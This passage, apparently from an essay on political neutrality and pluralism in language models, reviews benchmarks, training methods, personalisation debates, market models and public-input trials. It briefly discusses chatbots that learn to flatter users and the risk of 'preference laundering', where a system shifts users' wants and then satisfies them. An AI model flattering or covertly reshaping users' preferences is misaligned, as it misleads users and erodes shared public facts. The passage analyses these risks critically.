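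The main risk of reflective neutrality is that users hear less from the other side. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split people's written responses to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the model had information about the user's beliefs. A test that leaves out the user's beliefs can therefore overstate the range of views that users see after revealing theirs.

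### Three kinds of pluralism and one street plan

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism for a model. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with an invented example about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In it, 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access for cars.

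**Overton pluralism** requires one answer to set out every reasonable view:

M(x) = W(x)

W(x) is the Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A good answer would explain all three positions. It might say that broad expansion makes streets quieter, that exemptions let disabled residents and delivery drivers through, and that some shopkeepers depend on customers who drive.

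**Steerable pluralism** requires the model to take a stated perspective faithfully:

M(x, a) reflects a

Here *a* could be an instruction to prioritise access for people with limited mobility. It isn't enough for the answer to change, because a model could follow the instruction by relying on a stereotype. It might assume that everyone with limited mobility opposes car-free streets, although some may find such streets easier to cross.

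**Distributional pluralism** requires the model's answers to occur in the same proportions as in a population G:

P(model answers y) ≈ P(a member of G answers y)

If a researcher asked the question 1,000 times, the model should support broad expansion about 500 times, exemptions 300 times and current access 200 times. Such a model is useful for trying out a survey before paying for real respondents, but it is a poor adviser for a resident, because someone who asks once has a one-in-five chance of hearing only the case for current access.

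A model can satisfy one definition and fail another. A model that gives one view per answer can match the 50:30:20 split exactly, even though each answer covers only one of the three views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* suggests that post-training moves models toward covering more views in each answer. Post-trained models gave longer answers that combined information the base model had spread over several shorter ones. A model's answers may therefore be similar partly because each one already contains several views.

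Averages over many users can also mislead, as they did for the reflective model above. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that a model's overall output can be pluralistic even when its answers to people who have stated a view are not. Testers need to check answers to particular users as well as the overall output.

Counting views isn't enough to establish Overton pluralism either, because a model can pad its answer. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair two measures:

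coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose an answer explains broad expansion and exemptions, leaves out current access, and adds two proposals that nobody in the city supports. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 2/4. Adding more invented proposals would lower its validity without raising its coverage.

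### Why a claim of pluralism must name its population

A model can match a city's overall opinions perfectly and still be wrong about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with an invented yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size. Suppose the groups are city-centre residents and suburban residents, and the question is whether to expand car-free streets.

| | Real support | Support according to the model |
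|---|---|---|
| City centre | 80% | 20% |
| Suburbs | 20% | 80% |
| Whole city | 50% | 50% |

The model's total is right because its two errors cancel:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

A council that used this model to estimate support across the city would get the correct answer. If it used the model to choose a district for the first car-free street, it would pick the suburbs, where most people oppose the idea. The claim that the model "represents public opinion" would be true for the city as a whole but badly wrong for two other populations.

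Naming smaller groups creates a different problem, because surveys may contain too few people from each. A survey of 1,000 residents might include only eight disabled suburban women over 65, and a percentage based on eight people is very unreliable. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model can exaggerate the differences between groups. If residents of the centre and the suburbs agree about bus fares, a faithful model should show them agreeing.

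Many studies don't meet this standard. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 had both a clear pluralistic goal and a population defined by evidence from real people. The four works on Overton pluralism that met the review's criteria all used a general population. None tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular subgroup, or compared its coverage between countries.

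### How much of the range of views models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by asking people how well models' answers represented them. Each of 1,208 Americans received three questions from a set of 60 on politics and other subjects such as religion, work and family. Participants wrote a short opinion, voted on other people's opinions, and rated eight models' answers from 1 (my perspective is not at all represented) to 5 (fully represented).

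The team then grouped participants who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4. On gun control, for example, the team found six viewpoints. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would cover two of the six and score 0.33. A second version of the score is based on the share of people instead of viewpoints, so this answer would score 0.66.

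The models scored 0.39 on average, from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models satisfied it raised the score to only 0.69. On the 15 political questions, the models scored between 0.22 and 0.36. The version that counts people averaged higher, at 0.48. But an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, more than every model except DeepSeek V3.

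These scores don't mean that the models left out three fifths of all views, because people may give a 3 to an answer that describes their view accurately in one paragraph out of four but is mostly about other people's opinions. The team checked how the rankings changed with slightly lower thresholds, down to 3.6, but this wouldn't settle whether people were rating if their view appeared or how prominent it was.

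Some viewpoints also rest on very little evidence. About 60 people answered each question, and the team sometimes divided them into more than a dozen groups. On gay conversion therapy, the published shares imply that 11 of the 13 viewpoints each belonged to a single person. One person's rating then counted as much as the average rating of a large group. The version of the score that counts people rather than viewpoints avoids this problem, but a model can score well on it while neglecting small minorities.

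Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with ordinary Americans' ratings of political slant, described earlier. Models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), but this is not good evidence that developers have to choose between neutrality and pluralism. The comparison included only seven models, and with so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about a third of the time. The pattern is still plausible, because a bland centrist answer can seem unslanted while representing hardly anyone's views.

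To test newer models without recruiting more people, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated them. On the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, the lowest of any model. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and human scores, but this overstates how reliable the predictions are, because the team replaced the ratings of only one model at a time and kept the human scores for the other seven. Comparing all eight predicted scores directly with the human ones gives a correlation of about 0.26, largely because Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest score and people gave it the second lowest.

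*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by models with human ones. When told to write as different people, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics in the human reviews, but all the models covered far fewer of the perspectives on those topics. Similarly, an answer on immigration could mention wages, housing and culture but give the same side's view of each. It would look broad to a reader who checked only which topics it covered.

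### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can train a model to cover more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, February 2026) describes a method that works on small models. The model first lists the perspectives on a situation and then summarises them for the reader. A second model compares the meaning of each listed perspective with a set of reference perspectives. The response can score up to 1.5 points for covering the references, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for correct formatting.

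A perspective the model lists counts only if it and a reference perspective are each other's best match, and each reference counts only once. Otherwise "car-free streets are safer" and "fewer people get hurt on car-free streets" might count as two different views. When the researchers removed the reward for avoiding repetition, the model's responses kept getting longer, but coverage didn't improve.

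The table compares the trained models with models that the researchers explicitly told to cover many views. Higher scores are better.

| Model | The researchers' own test | Adapted OvertonBench test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, instructed | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

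On the researchers' own test, a small trained model easily beat GPT-5.4. On an outside benchmark, from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the gains from training were smaller and GPT-5.4 came first. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored this benchmark, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the human ratings. Training evidently helps, but part of the improvement was specific to the kind of perspectives the models had trained on.

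Despite their name, the "human reference perspectives" were also originally generated by a language model and then reviewed by people. The researchers then used language models to remove duplicates and add perspectives where a situation had fewer than five. Reviewers can reject bad suggestions but may not notice views that no model suggested. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

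### Who decides which views are reasonable

Overton pluralism requires a list of reasonable views, and any such list leaves something out. Rawls deliberately used "reasonable" loosely. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A developer can add restrictions, for instance for safety.

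Under the definition, a view belongs in the answer if it is either popular or supported by good evidence. The answer would therefore include a false rumour that a third of a town believes without good evidence, as well as a careful scientific finding that few people have heard of.

The popularity test also needs a threshold. Only 20% of the city supports keeping current car access, so an answer about car-free streets would include that view at a threshold of 10% but not at 25%. Counting only suburban residents could change which views qualify. Any threshold also favours ideas that are already widely accepted. A model limited to popular views in 1850 would probably have left out votes for women.

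Poole-Dayan and colleagues set no threshold and counted every group they found as part of the window, even groups of one. This is generous to minorities, but a model would have to represent even a participant who misunderstood the question. Experts could screen the views instead, but Sorensen and colleagues note that this is hard for many questions. Experts may also judge evidence about traffic well but have no special authority on how much a quiet street is worth.

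Models already express a limited range of political positions. *POW* (2025) gave models writing tasks designed to draw out political positions indirectly. It found that they rarely expressed extreme authoritarian positions or ones that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. The paper suggests that developers may consider these positions too radical. That seems unlikely for the second group, which includes the views of ordinary free-market liberals. The result could also come from a shortage of such writing in the training text or from a quirk of the Political Compass, which the paper used to define the positions.

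No method of choosing which views an answer should cover is neutral, but some are easier to check. A developer could publish the views it expects answers to cover on a sample of questions, and say who proposed them and who rejected others. Critics could then object that a particular view was missing. At present they have to infer the developer's choices from the model's answers.

### When balance misleads

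Giving opposing views equal space can create false balance, making them seem equally well supported. Suppose ten good studies have measured air pollution on streets that became car-free, and nine found that it fell. An answer with one paragraph on the nine studies and one on the tenth would imply that researchers are evenly divided. A model would do better to state that nearly all the evidence shows a drop in pollution and explain why the tenth study might differ. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although they note that language models struggle to do this.

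Evidence that expanding a city's car-free streets would reduce pollution doesn't settle whether the city should expand them. Somebody can accept that pollution would fall and still oppose the plan because it makes life harder for people who need to drive. A model therefore has to separate questions of fact, where its answer should follow the evidence, from questions of value, where it should set out the main positions. It makes a mistake if it treats the fall in pollution as a matter of opinion or presents expansion as the scientific answer.

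In the test by Fisher and colleagues, this choice strongly affects how a model is judged. They wanted models to answer questions about human rights directly, and counted it against Claude 3.5 Sonnet that 68.8% of its answers set out several views. For good-faith questions about political conspiracy theories, they treated several views as the right response, which GPT-4o gave 82.4% of the time. One could argue for the reverse, since human rights are partly a matter of values, while many conspiracy theories make factual claims that the evidence contradicts. Presenting several views on a conspiracy theory is defensible if the user has asked for the arguments on both sides and the answer also makes clear which side the evidence supports.

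Many political questions are harder to sort. Studies of how immigration affects wages, for instance, can reach different results depending on the country, the period and which workers they count. A model should report that disagreement without implying that every study is equally good. Training a model to be truthful won't necessarily keep it even-handed on such questions, since most of the truth-trained reward models described earlier leaned left.

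## The case for one standard model, for user-tuned models and for combinations

A chatbot could set out the main views on immigration in the same way for everybody, or it could learn which views each user wants to hear. Either approach could count as neutral or pluralistic under some definition, so a company needs other reasons to choose between them. The best reasons concern what citizens need to argue with each other and who has power over the answers.

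### The argument for a standard model

For political subjects, the argument has four premises:

1. People can settle political disagreements by argument only if they share most of the relevant facts.
2. A standard model gives everyone the same facts, and a user-tuned model may not.
3. Outsiders can check one default far more thoroughly than millions of personal versions.
4. A system that learns from each user's reactions learns to flatter.

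Shared facts matter because the two speakers in the town debate may each conclude that the other is lying if they know only the studies that support their own side. Even Gârbacea, whose 2026 position paper defends personalisation, accepts that public discussion needs some common information. But in the best audit of real accounts, ChatGPT's memory changed its answers only slightly, and mostly in emphasis. The need for shared facts is therefore a better argument against user-tuned models that could be built in future than against the products people use now.

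The stronger argument for a standard model is that it is easier to check. Suppose a memory system has 100 million users and gives badly slanted answers to one in 10,000 of them. That is 10,000 people, yet an audit of 160 randomly chosen accounts would have a 98% chance of missing them all. An audit of a standard model tests the answers that everyone gets. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues add in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) that a personalised system keeps changing in response to feedback, so even a thorough check soon goes out of date.

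The claim about flattery is too strong. People preferred the more agreeable answer in one set of ratings described earlier and the less agreeable one in another. Standard models also flatter, because they can react to an opinion in the user's question without knowing anything else about the user. But fitting a model to each user does remove one protection, because the ratings of a user who rewards agreement can decide the outcome in a personal reward model, while thousands of other people's ratings outweigh them in pooled training.

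### What a single default costs

One objection to a standard model is that no default is neutral. As the previous section explained, no default is neutral in its effect on opinion, but one can come much closer to treating two named sides equally. The developer still has to judge which sides count, but that doesn't show that every default is equally slanted.

A second objection is that a single default serves people with minority preferences badly, since training on pooled ratings can make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Gârbacea adds that the problem grows when people differ in several ways. If 60% of people share the majority's preference on each of three unrelated features, such as formality, length and directness, 22% (0.6 cubed) share it on all three, and the other 78% get a model that is wrong for them in at least one respect.

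The raters may not even represent the majority, a problem Kirk and colleagues call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one early OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half the data, and in an Anthropic project, roughly 20 workers supplied 80%.

Users can ask a standard model for something different, but many don't know what they could ask for. The objection that a standard model serves some users badly is therefore a good one about style. It is weak on questions of fact, such as who won an election, because a correct answer doesn't serve any user badly.

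The most serious objection to a single standard model is that whoever controls its default can move all its users in the same direction. Most users have little influence over how developers design these systems, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) warns that a shared slant could make opinion more uniform. It could also split the public into people who treat AI as an authority and people who see it as a tool of manipulation.

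The company keeps this power even if it fits the model to each user, because it still decides what the system learns about people and which answers to reward. It could also favour a candidate more discreetly through personal versions, which critics can't see, than through a default that everybody gets.

### Gârbacea's case for user-tuned models

Gârbacea argues that pooling preferences treats legitimate disagreement as noise. An expert and a beginner want different explanations of the same subject, and neither is mistaken. People also differ in political ideology and attitudes to risk, and averaging their preferences imposes somebody's values. The paper cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine people's rankings while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models and uses it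 only to support the idea that every way of combining preferences involves value judgements.

On this view, a personal model is a "Pareto improvement", meaning that users with unusual preferences get better answers and everyone else's stay as good as before. As evidence, Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. But LaMP measures how well a model fits the user, not how well it answers political questions. In the tests on real people described earlier, personal reward models added only one to three correct predictions per hundred.

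When a model is fitted to a user's politics, some of the harm falls on other people, so the claim that nobody loses fails there, though it is convincing for formality or reading level. If the debater hears only about studies that support stricter limits, she may be delighted with her chatbot, but how she votes affects her neighbours too.

Gârbacea separates behaviour with external effects, such as factual accuracy, from behaviour that mainly affects the user. Gârbacea would require accuracy to be the same for everyone and let style, tone and emphasis vary. But emphasis belongs in the first group, at least for political answers, because it can slant an answer without making anything in it false.

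On information bubbles, Gârbacea's answer is to personalise subject to a minimum of diversity. In symbols, the system would choose the answer *y* for user *u* that solves

maximise satisfaction(y, u), subject to diversity(y) ≥ d

For example, a system might choose among three answers about immigration that cover one, two and three of the main positions, and the user would rate them 9, 7 and 5 out of 10. With no minimum number of positions (*d*), the system picks the first. With *d* = 2 it picks the second, and with *d* = 3 it picks the third, which is what a good standard model would have written. The result depends on *d*, so the most important question is who sets it, and the proposal leaves that open. The proposal also needs a reliable measure of diversity, and existing measures of how many views an answer covers give conflicting results.

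Gârbacea adds that many people would rather not be in a bubble, and that a system could learn this preference too. That may help users who state the preference. But someone can sincerely ask for challenging answers and then rate them poorly, and Gârbacea doesn't explain which preference the system should follow.

Gârbacea's reply to worries about manipulation is less persuasive. It holds that making everyone use a model built for the majority is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. A default that suits some users poorly is unfair to them, but it isn't manipulation unless it gets around their judgement. The safeguards Gârbacea proposes are a better answer. Users could inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, or opt out, and outside auditors and hostile testers would look for abuse.

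These safeguards would have to address what Gârbacea calls "preference laundering", in which a system gradually changes what users want and then satisfies the new wants. High ratings couldn't reveal this, because the users would be content. Tailoring has added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in single conversations, but that is weak evidence about its effect when a system talks with the same person for months.

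### When competition serves each user

Safeguards need somebody to enforce them. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether competition between companies could help enforce them, even if every company's goals differ from those of its users.

Their mathematical model has two kinds of player. Providers supply chatbots and care about what users do, such as buying a drug or voting for a candidate. Users want to choose the best action but lack some relevant facts. The providers first commit to rules for how their chatbots will converse. Each user then picks one provider, talks to its chatbot and acts. In the "personalised game", a provider can set different rules for different users, and users see only the rules that apply to them. In the "anonymous game", each provider has one public set of rules for everybody.

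The main theorem needs a condition called Weak Market Alignment:

provider *j*'s payoff ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢ · Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + constant

user *i*'s payoff ≈ Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + constant

Here *y* stands for the facts, aᵢ is what user *i* does, and Fⱼᵢ is how much provider *j* likes that action. The weights λ and *w* can't be negative. Some mixture of the providers' goals has to add up to the user's goals, but no single provider has to share them. For example, one provider might want people to vote for low taxes and another for well-funded schools. The goals of a voter who cares about both are a mixture of the two, although each provider is biased from her point of view.

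If the condition holds, then in every equilibrium of the personalised game (a situation in which no provider gains by changing its rules alone) user *i* receives at least

payoff from a perfectly aligned provider − 2ε_U − 2ε_P · μᵢ

The perfectly aligned provider in this comparison knows only what the relevant providers all know. The two ε terms measure the error in the equations above for users and for providers. The number μᵢ, the sum of wⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ, is large when the providers whose goals resemble the user's care little about that user.

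The proof starts by assuming that a voter gets less than this. Any of the relevant providers could offer her the ideal chatbot without changing anybody else's, and she would switch to it. In an equilibrium none of them wants to do this, so each must like her present choice about as much as the one she would make with better information. Her own goals are a mixture of theirs, so the same must be true of her, which contradicts the assumption.

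This argument fails with one public set of rules. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example, and the following story adds numbers to it. Two companies know which of 20 candidates would be best for two voters, Ines and Jonas, who want the same thing. A voter gains 1 by picking the right candidate, 0.1 by staying at home and, on average, 0.05 by guessing. Company A gains 0.25 if Ines picks the right candidate and 0.75 if Jonas stays at home. Company B's interests are the reverse.

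| What happens | Company A | Company B | Each voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules, nobody learns the answer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Public rules, one company tells both voters | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Personal rules, A tells Ines and B tells Jonas | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Under public rules, a company that told one voter would also tell the other, which would cut its payoff from 0.75 to 0.25, so both companies stay silent. Under personal rules, A gains by telling only Ines, and B by telling only Jonas. When both do this, the companies end up worse off than if they had stayed silent, and both voters do much better.

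The example shows only that a shared model can fail. Collina and colleagues also prove that public rules serve everyone well if the companies' goals are mixtures of the users' goals and the chatbots can reveal all their information. Under similar conditions, a public chatbot can do nearly as well by first asking users who they are. A standard model that follows stated preferences may therefore provide much of the same benefit without a hidden profile.

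Collina and colleagues checked the market condition against survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of the models' answers matched each group better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match. Among the ideological groups, very conservative Americans were the hardest to match. These results give the condition modest support, because the models weren't competing for users and the researchers defined the payoffs so that the providers' half of the condition held automatically. The researchers also measured average errors, but the theorem depends on the worst errors.

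A market that fully met the condition could still be bad for public debate. In the theorem, each user's payoff depends only on the facts and that user's own action, so it leaves out the harm that one person's false beliefs do to others. If a voter benefits from repeating her party's line whether or not it is true, information has no value to her, and a chatbot that taught her nothing would serve her perfectly by the theorem's standard.

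The condition is also easier to meet when providers lean in different directions, but Rozado worries about that kind of market. As it becomes cheaper to adapt models to an ideology or a religion, Rozado expects that users may choose those that confirm their beliefs, which would deepen polarisation. This forecast isn't based on an experiment. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that users choose the chatbot that best informs their decisions rather than the one that agrees with them. Real people probably do some of each. Rozado's remedy is closer to a shared standard for all companies. Models would stick to accurate facts and take no side on lawful questions of value, and independent organisations would monitor them.

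### Fixed limits with choices inside them

Most practical proposals combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) proposed better defaults, user customisation within broad limits, and public input on the defaults and the limits. It warned that unlimited customisation could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It also said building a "single, monolithic AI system" would break the company's promise to avoid concentrating power.

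A month later, Kirk and colleagues published a more detailed scheme with three tiers. Under it, every model provider must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence. Companies may add their own restrictions and requirements. Users set their preferences within those limits, and a lower tier can never override a higher one. For example, if a company required its chatbot to give several views on legalising cannabis, users could not turn that off.

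Under the scheme, refusals also differ by tier. The chatbot would mostly refuse requests that break the legal limits, but it could give a warning or an explanation when a request breaks a company's own limits. Kirk and colleagues suggest that political views could vary between users as long as they stay within liberal democratic values, which would rule out a fascist chatbot. Gârbacea is more cautious and would allow personalisation on value-laden subjects only with transparency, user control and protection against reinforcing harmful patterns.

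OpenAI's current rules have a similar structure. According to the *Model Spec* (2025), personalisation in products like ChatGPT should never override any principle above the level of a "guideline", the lowest level in the rulebook. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Both commitments cover OpenAI's own products but not chatbots that other companies build on its models.

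Kirk and colleagues concede that limits of this kind are hard to enforce once a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone with the skill and the hardware can run a version without the limits. They don't say how a company should decide which restrictions to add beyond those the law requires, though most political disputes are about these added restrictions.

How users express their choices affects whether anyone can check the result. Memory written in free text allows an unlimited number of versions of a chatbot, so they cannot all be tested. Three political settings with four options each would make 64 versions. Running Anthropic's 1,350 matched pairs on every version would take 86,400 pairs, which is practical for an automated test. A few defaults for different communities would also be testable. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a design that connects a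 general model to small models representing particular cultures or outlooks.

### Asking the public where the limits belong

Fixed limits reduce the original problem but don't remove it, because whoever sets them still has power over everyone. OpenAI has tried to share that power. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules democratically.

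OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later trial in which the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is debatable, and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

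OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less willing to change rules higher up in the Spec.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI chose the prompts, and the reasoning model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. The company also focused on preferences that participants shared, whereas the difficulty with issues like abortion or immigration is that people don't share a preference.

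The trial was closer to a survey than to deliberation. Each participant judged responses alone, without hearing others' reasons or weighing wider effects such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Using models to process the replies also risks distorting them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that model-written summaries of public input under-represent minority views and change with the order of contributions.

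In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on a constitution written from public input. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that it performed as well as or better than the model trained on the company's own constitution. So rules based on public input needn't make a model worse. It is harder to test whether the public would accept those rules as legitimate, and the company still decides whether to adopt them.

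### Four requests and what the user may set

A company first has to decide what kind of question it is dealing with. Fisher and colleagues compare a fixed decision tree, which outsiders can inspect but which handles awkward cases badly, with a process that learns from users' choices, which is more flexible but tends to favour the majority. With limits like those above, a reasonable division for four common requests would be:

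| Request | The same for everyone | What the user may set | When the model may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are childhood vaccines safe? | The evidence on benefits and side effects | Length, reading level, which worry to address first | If asked to invent evidence |
| Is abortion wrong? | The law and the medical facts | One view or several, and which moral tradition to argue from | If asked for its own verdict |
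| Who won the 2020 election? | Joe Biden won | The amount of detail | Never |
| Does immigration lower wages? | The range of findings and why they differ | The country, period and workers to focus on | Never |

Users should have more freedom to remove some refusals than others. They should be able to switch off a chatbot's reluctance to write lawful partisan speeches, because that reluctance doesn't protect anyone else. Refusals to write threats, or messages designed to exploit a particular person's fears, protect third parties and should stay. Users could also add refusals, for example by telling a chatbot never to discuss the election. Blocking only the evidence against their own side would be a problem, because factual answers would then look complete when they weren't. Users who want only one side can ask for a speech instead, since readers won't mistake it for a summary of the evidence.

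When a parent asks about vaccines, some personal information should change the answer. A child's severe allergy may affect which vaccine is suitable, but the parent's political party does not. Ignoring the allergy to keep the answer standard would make it worse, and so would playing down the evidence because the parent distrusts the government. If the parent wants a speech against compulsory vaccination, the model should write it, since compulsion is a question of values as well as medicine, but it shouldn't invent vaccine injuries.

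The case for user-tuned answers is strongest on abortion. A Catholic student who wants to understand the Church's reasoning could save that preference so that she doesn't get a survey of every view each time she asks. There is still good reason for the model to withhold its own verdict. In a standard model, the verdict would push all users toward the same view, and in a user-tuned model, it would often repeat users' own opinions to them as if it were independent advice. But the model shouldn't refuse to give lawful information. Fisher and colleagues point out that a refusal can keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and it can also keep a woman from learning what her state's abortion law allows.

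There is almost nothing to personalise in an answer about who won the 2020 presidential election. Some users would prefer a chatbot that named Donald Trump as the winner, and a company competing for them might supply one, but neither demand nor a public vote on the chatbot's rules can change who won. A user can still ask for the arguments of those who dispute the result, and the answer should add that the courts rejected them. On election night, a chatbot should not name a winner to any user until there is one. Google's AI Mode, by contrast, withheld a settled result from American users.

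Whether immigration lowers wages is the hardest of the four, because the question is factual but the studies disagree. The woman preparing for the town debate may ask for a speech without rebuttals and save that as her preference. If she then asks what the research shows, that preference shouldn't apply, and she should get the same range of findings as her opponent, including those that weaken her case. She may limit the question to low-paid workers in her own region, as long as the answer mentions that other groups fared differently.
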